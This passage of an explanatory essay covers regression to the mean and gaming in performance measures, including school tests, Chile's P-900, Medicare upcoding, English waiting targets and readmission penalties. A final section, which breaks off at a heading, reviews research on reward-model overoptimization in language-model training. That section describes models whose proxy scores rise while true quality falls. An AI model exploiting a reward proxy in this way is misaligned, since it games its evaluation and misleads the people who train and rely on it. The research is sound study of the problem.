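An audit also stops working when people are rewarded for doing well on it. Koretz illustrates this with a magazine that picks interns by testing applicants on 40 words. The words are useful only because an applicant who knows more of them probably knows more of the thousands of others. If someone teaches every applicant the 40 words on the way to the test, the scores show only who paid attention to the lesson, not who has a wider vocabulary, even though the words are as well chosen as before.

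Replacing the 40 words each year would help, provided teachers couldn't guess the new ones. State tests tend not to meet that condition. Texas wrote new TAAS questions every year, but the topics, wording and graphics stayed similar. Some of this is deliberate, since a test that changed completely each year would make it hard to tell whether pupils had improved. In *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, Neal (2013) points out that officials often take a system designed only to measure pupils and use it to judge educators too.

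Klein and colleagues suggest using separate measures for the two purposes, with outsiders testing only a sample of pupils when the purpose is to judge schools. They also recommend periodic audits. But if schools knew that bonuses depended on the audit, they would prepare for it instead, and the state would need another audit to check the first. Even without bonuses, an audit can become less reliable if educators feel substantial pressure to raise scores. *Adapting to accountability* argues that this pressure is what matters, not the particular rewards or penalties attached.

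A former official exam can also become a useful audit once teachers stop preparing children for it, as Test C did in the unnamed district. Test C was the official exam there until 1986, and its scores then were open to the same doubts as those on Test B four years later.

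## When do difference-in-differences designs separate incentives from rebound?

Governments rarely assign incentives by lottery, the way the Kenyan trial did. They tend to introduce them everywhere at once, or to aim them at the schools and hospitals with the worst results. Economists then look for a group that the incentive didn't reach and compare how much the two groups changed. They call this method difference-in-differences, and whether it works depends mostly on why one group got the incentive and the other didn't.

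### The estimator and its assumption

The estimate is the change in one group minus the change in the other:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

Difference-in-differences takes the change in the average score of the treated group, which is exposed to the incentive, and subtracts the change in the comparison group's average. Suppose schools that can earn a bonus rise from 50 to 58 points while other schools rise from 60 to 63. The estimated effect is 8 − 3 = 5 points. The two groups can start at different levels, because a constant difference between them cancels out. But the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the bonus both averages would have changed by the same amount. Analysts can't test this directly because they never see what the treated schools would have scored without the bonus, so they usually check whether the two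 averages changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

Choosing the treated schools by a noisy score breaks the assumption. Suppose a program admits every school below a cutoff, and no school's true performance would have changed without it. By Kelley's formula, the gap between the two groups then shrinks by a share 1 − ρ, where ρ is the reliability of the scores, so

expected estimate = true effect + (1 − ρ) × (untreated before − treated before)

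In the earlier example, where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.64, the lowest-scoring fifth of schools average about 17.5 points below the rest. A program that did nothing for them would appear to raise their scores by 0.36 × 17.5 = 6.3 points. If officials instead gave the top fifth a prize that changed nothing, the prize would appear to lower the winners' scores by 6.3 points. Studying more schools would make these estimates more precise but would not remove the bias.

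### Chile's P-900 program

In 1990 Chile began a program called P-900 to help about 900 of its lowest-scoring schools. The schools got building repairs, textbooks, teacher training and after-school tutoring. Officials chose them mainly by their fourth graders' average score in 1988, with a separate cutoff in each of 13 regions. They openly described the program as "intensive care for schools," so staff may have felt some pressure along with the help.

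The P-900 program had a reputation for raising scores a good deal, and Chay and colleagues reproduced the evidence for it with a simple difference-in-differences comparison. P-900 schools gained more than other schools by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations of schools' gains, depending on the subject and period.

They then ran the same comparison for years before the program existed, using 1,565 schools with scores from both 1984 and 1988. They labeled the lowest fifth in 1984 as "treated," although no program of this kind was running. By 1988 these schools had gained 3.5 points more in math than the others. The estimate for the real program between 1988 and 1992 was 3.35 points.

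Making this comparison in a period with no intervention is a placebo test. It shows that rebound was large enough to produce the apparent effect. Subtracting one number from the other would not show that P-900 did nothing, because the 1984 scores came from an earlier testing system that covered fewer schools and may have had different noise.

The timing of the schools' bad results also points to rebound. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10, P-900 schools were about 10 points behind the others in language in 1984, about 14 behind in 1988, and about 10 behind again in 1990. Officials had picked the schools in an unusually bad year. The program's effect by 1990 would have been close to zero if measured from 1984 instead of 1988.

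To remove the rebound, Chay and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares schools just below a cutoff with schools just above it. Luck is nearly the same on both sides, so both groups should rebound by about the same amount. If the schools below the cutoff still gain more, the program is the likely reason. Few schools lie that close, so they also used the full sample and allowed for rebound with a smooth function of the 1988 score:

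gain = α + β × P + f(1988 score) + error

Here P is 1 for schools in the program and 0 for the rest. The function f absorbs the gradual tendency of lower scorers to gain more, and β is the jump in gains that remains. The table shows how the estimates of β changed, in percentage points of questions answered correctly. Most estimates have a standard error of about half a point.

| Method | Math, 1988–90 | Language, 1988–90 | Math, 1988–92 | Language, 1988–92 |
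|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple difference-in-differences | 2.19 | 4.26 | 3.35 | 5.34 |
| Allowing for the 1988 score (straight line) | 0.28 | 0.67 | 1.59 | 1.96 |
| Allowing for the 1988 score (cubic curve) | 0.18 | 0.30 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| Cubic curve, only schools within 2 points of the cutoff | not reported | not reported | 1.70 | 1.26 |

The apparent first-year effect almost vanishes. An effect of roughly 0.2 standard deviations is still present by 1992, and it remains when the sample is cut from 2,591 schools to the 392 nearest the cutoffs. The delay is plausible because the teacher training and tutoring began only in 1992.

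Officials hadn't followed the cutoffs strictly and had left out some schools that were small, remote or badly managed. Those schools may have differed from the rest in ways that affected their gains. Chay and colleagues therefore studied only urban schools with at least 15 fourth graders, where their estimated cutoffs correctly predicted the treatment of about 90 percent of schools. They also compared schools with the same 1988 score in different regions, since an average of 51, for example, fell below the cutoff in some regions and above it in others. Five such comparisons gave an average effect of about 2 points, close to the main result.

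Regression discontinuity fails if schools can manipulate which side of the cutoff they land on, because the schools on either side then differ by more than chance. Researchers usually check for this by testing whether scores bunch near the cutoff. In Chile this risk was small because schools took the 1988 test before the program existed.

The design used by Chay and colleagues separates the program's effect from rebound, but it doesn't distinguish gaming from real improvement. They acknowledge that some of the gain, even in the corrected figure, could have come from cheating or teaching to the test, which they had no data to assess.

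### Job training and Florida's school grades

Economists had the same problem when evaluating job training. In 1978 Orley Ashenfelter found that trainees' earnings dipped shortly before they enrolled. People often sign up for training after losing a job, and many would have found new work anyway. A comparison that starts from the dip includes their recovery in the estimated effect of the training. Evaluations of penalties for hospitals with unusually high readmission rates face the same problem.

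Moving the starting point to an earlier year, as in the calculation from Chile's 1984 scores, only partly solves the problem, because it assumes that everyone would have recovered fully without help. Starting from the dip assumes that nobody would have recovered more than the comparison group did. If some trainees lost their jobs permanently, the true effect is somewhere between the two estimates.

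Rebound became part of a political dispute in Florida. The state's A+ plan graded schools from A to F from 1999, and pupils at a school with two F grades in four years could use public money to attend a private school. In 2001 the political scientist Jay Greene reported that F schools had made larger gains than other schools and attributed this to the threat of losing pupils. Gregory Camilli and Katrina Bulkley objected the same year that regression to the mean could account for much of the difference. Greene had tried to address this problem by comparing the higher-scoring F schools with the lower-scoring D schools, a rough form of regression discontinuity.

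David Figlio and Cecilia Rouse returned to the question in 2006 with records for individual pupils in some Florida districts. The raw gains matched the early claims, but changes in who attended the schools explained most of the improvement in reading. Reading scores also improved much less on a national test with lower stakes than on the state test. Math scores improved on both tests, though the gains on the national test were mostly in the grade whose state scores counted. Florida's raw gains therefore probably had several causes, and correcting for rebound alone would not have separated them.

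### Hospital payment codes

Rebound is much less of a concern when an incentive changes for reasons unrelated to past results. But difference-in-differences still measures the whole response to the incentive, including both real improvement and manipulation. To attribute any of that response to gaming, an investigator needs a second outcome that responds to true performance but not to manipulation, such as the independent measures used to audit schools.

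*How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) had several such outcomes. Medicare, the US government's insurance program for older people, pays hospitals a fixed price per patient that depends on the diagnosis group. Many groups came in pairs, as NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011) explains. For an irregular heartbeat, for example, a higher-paying code covered patients who had complications or were at least 70, and a lower-paying code covered everyone else. Analysts found that patients without complications cost about the same at any age, so Medicare dropped the age rule in 1988 and recalculated the prices. Prices rose by 11 percent on average for the higher-paying codes and fell by 6 percent for the lower-paying ones.

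The change affected 43 percent of Medicare admissions, and no hospital's unusually good or bad performance had triggered it. Hospitals responded by shifting patients into the higher-paying codes (upcoding) and collected an extra $330 million to $425 million a year. The shift was larger in code pairs whose price gap had widened more, and for-profit hospitals shifted the most. In *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*, Dafny and Dranove (2006) estimated that upcoding could add five or more percentage points to a hospital's operating margin.

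If the patients had really been sicker, their care should have changed too. Dafny found little sign that hospitals admitted more patients in the affected groups or, except for elective diagnoses, gave them longer stays, more surgery or more intensive care. Hospitals did spend the money on care, but they spent it across all diagnosis groups, and the severity recorded in the affected groups rose without a matching change in treatment.

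This makes a sicker group of patients an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't prove that the new codes were false. Before 1988, a 75-year-old qualified for the higher payment by age alone, so hospital staff had no financial reason to record a complication. Afterward they had one, and some of the new codes may have described real complications that staff had previously left out, which would not have changed treatment either.

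Checking whether codes were accurate requires reading the patients' charts. Auditors from the US health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) had done this for 173 admissions from 1985 in one group of metabolic disorders. They concluded that 19.3 percent belonged in a different group, and projected that the errors had cost Medicare $19.9 million. Wrong codes were therefore common even before the price change. When a later OIG inspection found that accuracy had improved, the agency running Medicare suggested that hospitals' growing experience, outside review and training had helped. That kind of general improvement can't easily explain why the shift Dafny found was largest where the price gap had widened most.

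Hospitals don't always respond to price gaps in this way. Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2019), in *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, examined a later Medicare reform. They found that before the reform, hospitals used high-paying codes more often where the price gap was wider, but they found no such link afterward.

A hospital's actual change in revenue after a payment reform includes any upcoding, so it doesn't cleanly measure the hospital's exposure to the reform. In *Regulated Revenues and Hospital Behavior*, Gross, Sacarny and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by applying the payment rules from a 2008 reform to each hospital's pre-reform patients. The hospital's response to the reform therefore couldn't affect the predicted change in revenue.

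Figures on coding are hard to interpret without a comparison group. Medical Economics' *Are hospitals upcoding patients to boost revenue?* reports a RAND study of five states in which hospitals' documentation of the most intensive care rose by 41 percent between 2011 and 2019. The rise could reflect upcoding, fuller records or sicker patients, and we can't tell from the percentage alone how much each contributed.

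### Diagnoses in private Medicare plans

Many older Americans get Medicare coverage through private insurers. The government pays these insurers more for members with more serious recorded diagnoses, but diagnoses don't affect most payments to doctors and hospitals in traditional Medicare. An analyst can't simply compare the records of people in private plans and traditional Medicare, because healthier people may be more likely to choose private plans.

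Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, studied everyone on Medicare in an area, whether they had private or traditional coverage. When people switch to private plans, the health of this whole population stays the same, so if its average risk score (a forecast of medical costs based on recorded diagnoses) rises, the plans must be recording more illness for the same people. For example, if private plans' share of enrollment grows by 10 percentage points and the average risk score rises by 1 percent, the plans are recording about 10 percent more risk than traditional Medicare would. Geruso and Layton estimate the actual difference at 6 to 16 percent.

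This method relies on its own version of the parallel trends assumption, so it would overestimate the effect if private plans grew fastest in places where people were becoming sicker. It also can't show which records are more accurate, since private plans may exaggerate illness and traditional Medicare may understate it.

### Waiting times in England and Scotland

In 1999 the UK government handed control of health policy in Scotland to a new administration in Edinburgh. The next year, England announced a limit on how long patients could wait for nonemergency hospital admission. The limit started at 18 months and was to fall in steps to six months by the end of 2005. The government published each hospital's results and could dismiss managers who missed the target. This regime became known as "targets and terror." Scotland had a 12-month guarantee but no comparable penalties.

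There was little room for chance to produce a rebound in England, even though its waits were already longer, because these were national figures covering millions of admissions a year. The two countries' policies also diverged because of devolution, not because of one bad year.

In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) estimated that the targets cut the share of patients on waiting lists who had waited more than six months by about 20 percent, and the share who had waited a year or more by about 60 percent. They said their data could not reveal unintended consequences.

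A second paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), added outcomes that could. It estimated that the policy shortened the average wait by 13 days and the wait at the 90th percentile by 55 days. The paper's coefficients imply that the average wait fell by only about 4 days in England after the policy, while it rose by about 8 in Scotland. So roughly two-thirds of the estimated effect on the average wait depends on assuming that, without the policy, English waits would have lengthened as Scottish ones did.

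That assumption has some support. Propper and colleagues cite evidence that waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed trends similar to Scotland's. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales, which had similar policies and resources before 2001. An earlier version of that study also found that the targets reduced waiting. But the longest English waits had begun to fall relative to Scottish ones before the policy started, though by much less than afterward.

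Most of the checks found little sign of gaming. Relative to Scotland, English hospitals admitted 11 percent more nonemergency patients and added 8 percent more to their waiting lists, so they weren't meeting the target just by turning people away. Emergency admissions and lengths of stay showed no significant change. Waits didn't cluster just below the limit, although hospitals have less reason to aim just below a limit that drops every year.

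The death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points in England relative to Scotland, and by 2.1 points among emergency heart attack patients. Propper and colleagues take this as evidence that the quality of care did not suffer. But shorter waits for planned surgery are unlikely to help heart attack patients survive, so something else was probably improving faster in England, which casts doubt on the comparison. Within England, death rates were neither higher nor lower at hospitals under more pressure from the target.

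That measure of pressure was the share of a hospital's waiting patients who would pass the limit unless it treated them in the next three months. It helped to test whether hospitals were gaming the target by relabeling patients as "planned" admissions, such as those for a course of chemotherapy, which didn't count toward it. The share of planned admissions rose by 9.5 percentage points in England relative to Scotland, but the rise had begun before the policy, and hospitals under more pressure didn't add more planned patients than others. Propper and colleagues therefore concluded that the targets hadn't caused the rise.

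The same test did find manipulation of the lists. Hospitals could suspend patients who were supposedly not ready for treatment, which stopped the clock on their waiting time, or remove them from the list. For each extra percentage point of pressure, suspensions rose by 1.9 percent and removals by 2.7 percent, while admissions rose by 0.8 percent. Scotland's data weren't comparable, so comparing the two countries could not have revealed the manipulation.

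Propper and colleagues reason that this was probably not harmful gaming, because death rates didn't rise. Death rates are a weak test here, because someone who waits an extra four months in pain for a new hip is unlikely to die of it. A patient whom the hospital removed from the list and never treated also doesn't appear in its death rates. Propper and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Suspensions don't explain the shorter waits in the main estimate, though, because that estimate used the actual time from the decision to admit a patient to the admission.

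That measure still leaves out any delay before the decision. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and colleagues of English hospital records from 2006 to 2009. Official waits fell sharply, but the total time patients spent waiting did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in tests and consultations before joining the list. The study covers a later period than Propper and colleagues' comparison, so it may not apply to the first years of the targets. But total waiting time is a much better second outcome than mortality for judging whether patients got treatment sooner.

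## How much of the fall in Medicare hospital readmissions was real?

In 2010 Congress told Medicare to penalize hospitals whose patients came back unusually often within 30 days of going home. For the three conditions the penalties first covered, the readmission rate fell from 21.5 percent in 2007 to 17.8 percent in 2015. Early studies attributed much of the drop to the penalties. According to Ody and Cutler (2019), in *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, they did so because rates fell soon after the law passed and fell most at hospitals that stood to lose money. Later researchers argued that a change in record-keeping had exaggerated the overall drop and that luck explained most of the extra improvement at penalized hospitals.

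### How the penalty worked

The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program at first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. The penalties began in October 2012 and depended on patients treated between July 2008 and June 2011, according to the *Mandated report* (2018) from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. More than half of that period had passed before Congress created the program in March 2010, so hospitals could no longer change most of the results that decided the first penalties.

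For each condition, Medicare divides a hospital's readmissions by the number expected at an average hospital with similar patients. A ratio above 1 costs the hospital money. Gupta's *Online Appendix* (2020) sets out the formula, which amounts to

cut in payments = sum over conditions of (ratio − 1, or 0 if that is negative) × (condition's share of Medicare payments)

If a hospital has a ratio of 1.10 for heart failure, and heart failure accounts for 5 percent of its Medicare payments, the cut is 0.5 percent of its payments for all Medicare inpatients. The maximum cut was 1 percent at first and 3 percent from October 2014.

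Hospitals with sicker patients naturally have more readmissions, so Medicare adjusts for patients' risk. Researchers who track the national trend do something similar:

adjusted rate = average rate over the whole study × (actual rate / predicted rate)

The prediction uses patients' age, sex and the illnesses listed on their insurance claims. Suppose the average, actual and predicted rates are all 20 percent. If hospitals then list more illnesses for the same patients, and the predicted rate rises to 22 percent, the adjusted rate drops to 20 × 20/22 = 18.2 percent, even though just as many patients have come back.

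### Luck at the worst-rated hospitals

Medicare chose which hospitals to penalize by their past results, so some rebound was likely whatever the hospitals did. A 2019 study by Joshi and five colleagues, included in *Topics in U.S. Healthcare* (Joshi, 2022), measured this rebound. They sorted hospitals by their readmission ratios in the first penalty period and followed them for the next three years. They then repeated the comparison on an earlier period, and once more backward in time. The table gives the average ratios for heart failure.

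| Comparison | Hospitals that started above 1 | Hospitals that started at or below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, from 2008–11 to 2011–14 | 1.086 to 1.038 | 0.917 to 0.957 |
| Earlier period, from 2006–08 to 2008–11 | 1.089 to 1.044 | 0.915 to 0.948 |
| Backward, from 2008–11 to 2006–08 | 1.086 to 1.051 | 0.918 to 0.951 |

Good hospitals' ratios rose almost as much as poor hospitals' ratios fell, even though the penalties gave good hospitals no reason to get worse. That alone proves little, because the ratio compares each hospital with the national average. If poor hospitals really improve, the average improves too, and good hospitals look worse without having changed.

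The other two comparisons are more informative. Hospitals with high ratios in 2006–08 improved by 0.045 over the next three years, almost the same as the 0.048 after the first penalty period. This placebo test is imperfect because its follow-up period included 15 months after the law passed, when some hospitals may already have been responding. The backward comparison avoids that problem. Luck produces about the same change whether ratios are compared forward or backward in time, and the backward change was 0.035, or 73 percent of the 0.048 forward change.

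Joshi and colleagues also used a formula like Kelley's to calculate the expected rebound. They attributed 74.3 percent of the penalized hospitals' improvement to regression to the mean for pneumonia, 85.8 percent for heart failure and 86.5 percent for heart attack. These shares may be somewhat too high, because the calculation uses the correlation between the two periods and so counts real change as noise. But the backward comparison, which doesn't depend on the formula, also suggests that luck and ordinary drift account for most of the improvement.

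Ody and Cutler estimate that the remaining decline is about 0.35 percentage points larger at penalized hospitals than at others. Luck may matter less in later years. *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* examines changes between 2016 and 2019. In its sensitivity analysis, regression to the mean accounts for 35 to 48 percent of the improvement at hospitals with an incentive, depending on the condition.

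None of this can explain the fall in the national rate, because luck roughly cancels out across all hospitals.

### More diagnoses on the claim form

A 2018 study by Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues, summarized in the University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction*, examined 6.3 million admissions from 2008 to 2014. It attributed 63 percent of the reported reduction in readmissions to how hospitals coded diagnoses. The number of secondary diagnoses rose 39 percent at hospitals subject to the program and 20 percent at 1,115 control hospitals.

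Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise in recorded illness was manipulation and how much was sicker patients. The rise was largest where money was at stake, which looks like gaming, but one of the researchers suggested that hospitals might have recorded too few illnesses before the program.

Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, found a more mundane explanation in a change to the electronic form that hospitals used for Medicare claims. Until 2011, the form had room for only nine or ten diagnoses. Medicare introduced a version with room for 25 and encouraged hospitals to switch by January 2011. The share of admissions listing nine or ten diagnoses fell from 81 percent in November 2010 to 15 percent in January 2011, when 70 percent listed eleven or more. The share with eight or fewer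 barely changed.

Thousands of hospitals are unlikely to have independently found the same way to game their coding in the same two months. They also had limited scope to raise the program's risk scores, because the scores draw on claims from the year before the admission and leave out many diagnoses that appear only during the admission. The new form can also explain why coding rose more at hospitals in the program, because their patients had more illnesses and the old limit had cut off more of their diagnoses.

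To measure the effect, Ody and colleagues calculated patients' risk twice, once with every diagnosis and once with only the first nine on each claim, as under the old rule. The two adjusted readmission rates were practically identical until December 2010 and then diverged. Between the law's passage and the first penalties, the yearly decline in the rate was 1.04 percentage points larger than before with all diagnoses, but only 0.54 points larger with nine. The new form therefore produced 48 percent of the apparent acceleration.

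This kind of distortion is a recording artifact, a change in a score that comes from a change in the rules for recording the data. It differs from noise because a second count under the new rules would have found the same extra diagnoses, and from gaming because most hospitals were just filling in a longer form. The score model therefore needs a separate term to account for it.

Recording artifacts can distort the results of several of the usual tests. Averaging over more hospitals doesn't shrink them. The cluster of claims with nine or ten diagnoses resembles the clustering that suggests manipulation, but the limit on the form caused it. A comparison group removes the artifact only if the new rule affects both groups equally, and here it didn't. The most useful clue is when the score jumps. If it jumps in the month when a form changes, and not when a reward is introduced, the investigator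 should check whether the form change caused it.

Keeping the first nine diagnoses works only because hospitals tend to list the most important ones first. Ody and Cutler describe a check by Tsugawa and colleagues, who tried three ways of handling the longer lists. Patients seemed to get sicker in 2011 when the researchers counted all the diagnoses, but healthier when they counted eight chosen at random. Counting the first eight gave the most consistent results.

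Gilstrap, Wadhera and colleagues (2021) found a smaller effect from the form in *Association Between Diagnosis Code Expansion and Changes in 30-Day Risk-Adjusted Outcomes*, which studied heart attack and heart failure from 2009 to 2013. They confirmed that the number of recorded diagnoses jumped, but found that limiting them to nine changed the adjusted readmission rates by less than 0.2 percentage points. But their models included a separate term for each year, and one method multiplied each hospital's ratio by that year's unadjusted national rate. Either feature could hide the effect of a jump in coding that occurred at all hospitals at once. Ody and colleagues used one average for the whole period, which leaves the jump visible, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

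Readmissions really did fall. The dispute over risk adjustment doesn't affect unadjusted rates, and those fell too. MedPAC found that between 2010 and 2016 they dropped by 3.0 percentage points for heart attack, 2.2 for heart failure and 1.7 for pneumonia, compared with an average of 0.7 for conditions outside the program.

### Did the penalties cause the real part?

Readmission rates for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia started higher than those for other conditions, so their larger drops are weaker evidence for the program than they seem. If one rate falls from 20 to 18 percent and another from 10 to 9, both have fallen by a tenth, but a difference-in-differences estimate in percentage points shows an extra drop of 1 point for the first.

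Ody and colleagues found that, over the 30 months before penalties began, readmission rates for the program's conditions fell by 0.54 percentage points more than for other conditions. When they compared percentage changes instead, the extra fall was equivalent to about 0.25 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no significant difference between hospitals in the program and the small rural "critical access" hospitals exempt from it.

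They concluded that either the program had no effect, or it reduced readmissions everywhere, including for patients it didn't cover. The second possibility is plausible, because a hospital that improves its discharge instructions may well improve them for all its patients. If that happened, the program also partly affected the comparison groups, and difference-in-differences can't recover its effect.

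Gupta (2021) is more favorable to the program, estimating in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* that hospitals' responses to the penalty account for two-thirds of the observed decrease in readmissions. The study uses a feature of the penalty that Ody and Cutler explain. Poorer patients are more likely to return to the hospital, but Medicare's risk adjustment at first ignored income, so hospitals with many poor patients faced larger expected penalties for a reason other than bad luck. Those hospitals also reduced readmissions more.

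Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a regression-kink design. A hospital pays no penalty for a condition if its ratio is below 1, and above 1 the penalty grows with the ratio. If penalties change behavior, the relationship between a hospital's past ratio and its later readmissions should bend at 1. Regression to the mean would not be expected to produce a bend there. Ziedan and Kaestner found little effect. They also argue that a small effect should be expected, since hospitals can't easily tell which readmissions are preventable and have few proven ways to prevent them.

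Neither design is conclusive. Gupta's design would overstate the effect if hospitals with poorer patients were already catching up for other reasons. A kink design is most informative about hospitals near a ratio of 1, where the penalties are smallest, so it could miss a response among the worst performers.

### Did hospitals just avoid readmitting people?

A hospital can also lower its readmission rate by keeping a returning patient for "observation." The patient may spend the night in a hospital bed, but Medicare classes the stay as outpatient care, so it doesn't count as a readmission. This would be gaming in the ordinary sense if the patient needed to be admitted.

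Observation stays increased slightly faster after the program began. MedPAC concluded that the increase could offset only a small share of the fall in readmissions. Observation stays grew at a similar rate among patients who had not recently been in the hospital, whose stays couldn't affect the penalty. One possible reason is that Medicare's auditors began reviewing hospital admissions in 2010, which gave hospitals a separate motive to avoid admitting people.

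*Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* tests whether hospitals lowered readmissions by relabeling them as observation stays. It counts those stays as readmissions and compares the result with the usual measure. After the program was announced, the decline in readmissions for the conditions it targeted sped up by 0.41 percentage points a year on the usual measure and by 0.39 points with observation stays included. Relabeling therefore explains very little of the change in trend.

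But counting observation stays misses patients whom a hospital sends home. *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department* (Hsuan, Carr and colleagues, 2020) used data on 9.9 million patients to study what happened when discharged patients came back to an emergency department. The program was associated with 1.4 percent fewer readmissions from the emergency department and, more worryingly, 1.2 percent fewer among patients whose symptoms usually call for admission. An earlier version of *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* also lists better treatment and changes in whom hospitals admit as the two ways they reduced readmissions. The published version attributes about half of the reduction to better treatment.

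Hospitals may also discourage patients from returning, so that they go elsewhere. *Robust policy evaluation from large-scale observational studies* raises this possibility and notes that readmissions to a different hospital increased after the program began. But this explanation for the lower rates has a weakness. Medicare penalizes the first hospital wherever the patient is readmitted, so turning someone away helps that hospital only if no other hospital admits them.

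Mortality is a rough check on whether hospitals refused patients who needed care. Gupta found that heart attack mortality fell. MedPAC found that unadjusted mortality fell for heart attack and pneumonia but rose for heart failure. The rise may be because admitted patients were sicker, since heart failure admissions per person fell by 14 percent as doctors treated milder cases outside the hospital. Risk-adjusted mortality fell for all three conditions, but the adjustment raises the same doubts about coding as it does for readmission rates.

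### Can the estimates be added?

Ibrahim and colleagues' 63 percent and Joshi and colleagues' 74 percent are shares of different things, so it is meaningless to add them and conclude that they explain 137 percent of the improvement.

| Study | Change it explains | Share due to an artifact | What the authors regard as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Improvement at penalized hospitals relative to the national average, 2008–11 to 2011–14 | 74 to 87% from luck | At most a small extra improvement at penalized hospitals; a general decline is possible |
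| Ibrahim and colleagues | Fall in the adjusted rate, 2008 to 2014 | 63% from coding | Up to 37%, by subtraction |
| Ody and colleagues | Faster fall in the adjusted rate, April 2010 to September 2012 | 48% from the new form | 1.35 percentage points, which the program may not have caused |
| Gupta | Observed fall in readmissions | No estimate | Two-thirds came from hospitals' responses to the penalty |
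| Ziedan and Kaestner | Effect of the penalty | No estimate | Little or no effect |

The 63 and 48 percent figures can't be added together either. Both measure the effect of extra diagnoses, over different periods and with different methods, so the sum would mostly count the same effect twice.

Ody and colleagues' figures can be added together because they cover the same hospitals, conditions and months. Over the 30 months before penalties began, the adjusted readmission rate fell by about 3.05 percentage points with all diagnoses included. About 1.3 points of that came from the new form. Another 0.4 points would have happened anyway if the slow decline before 2010 had continued. The remaining 1.35 points were a real decline that began around the time the law passed.

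On these figures, a little under 60 percent of the reported fall was real, meaning that fewer patients with comparable illnesses came back to the hospital. The penalties could have caused at most about 45 percent of it, unless the earlier decline would have stopped without them. How much of that they did cause is still in dispute, and some of it may have come from hospitals not admitting patients they should have admitted.

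## How much of reward-model overoptimization is regression to the mean?

Chatbot developers can't ask people to judge every answer, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted scores. At first the answers improve too, but past some point the predicted scores keep rising while people's ratings of the answers level off or fall. Researchers call this overoptimization.

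Some disappointment is inevitable because choosing the answer with the highest predicted score favors answers whose scores are too high by chance, as it does with schools. It is less obvious that regression to the mean can make the answers get worse.

### From human choices to a score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. Labelers compared two summaries of a post and chose the better one. The researchers then trained a reward model r so that the difference between two scores gives the probability of that choice:

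P(labelers prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A summary that scores one point more than another should win about 73 percent of the time.

Developers use such a score in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n answers from an unchanged model and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they repeatedly score the model's answers and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

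Both methods shift which answers come out. Researchers measure the shift with KL divergence:

KL = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / P₀(y))

Here P₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and P(y) is the probability after optimization. The sum is zero if the probabilities haven't changed, and it grows as answers that the starting model would rarely have given become more common. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n (with natural logarithms), which is 0.19 for n = 2, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. This keeps the model's answers similar to those in the reward model's training data.

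Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers liked the summaries more after light optimization against an early version of their reward model. With further optimization, quality fell short of the reward model's predictions, which eventually became "anti-correlated with human preferences."

### A rise and a fall

Measuring this decline precisely would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90 percent of those labels and kept the rest for testing. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the results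 with the gold model.

In almost every case gold reward rose and then fell. With the starting model's average set to zero and d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The α term describes the gain that optimization would bring without the later decline, and β describes how strongly the curve bends down. Together they determine where each curve peaks, how high the peak is, and where the gain falls back to zero.

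| Method | Peak at d = | Height of peak | Back to zero at d = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α/2β | α²/4β | α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(α/β − 1) | β × e^(α/β − 1) | e^(α/β) |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so gold reward peaked later and higher.

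One of their examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge." With n = 100, it was a rambling answer about a tornado. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With n = 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. So the gold model also scores some answers wrongly, and the experiment doesn't measure any gap between its scores and what people want.

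Gao and colleagues use Manheim and Garrabrant's categories to explain the two parts of the curve. They attribute the shortfall in slope, α, to regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on the proxy also selects for its noise. Most of the downturn, β, they attribute to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

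### What regression alone would do

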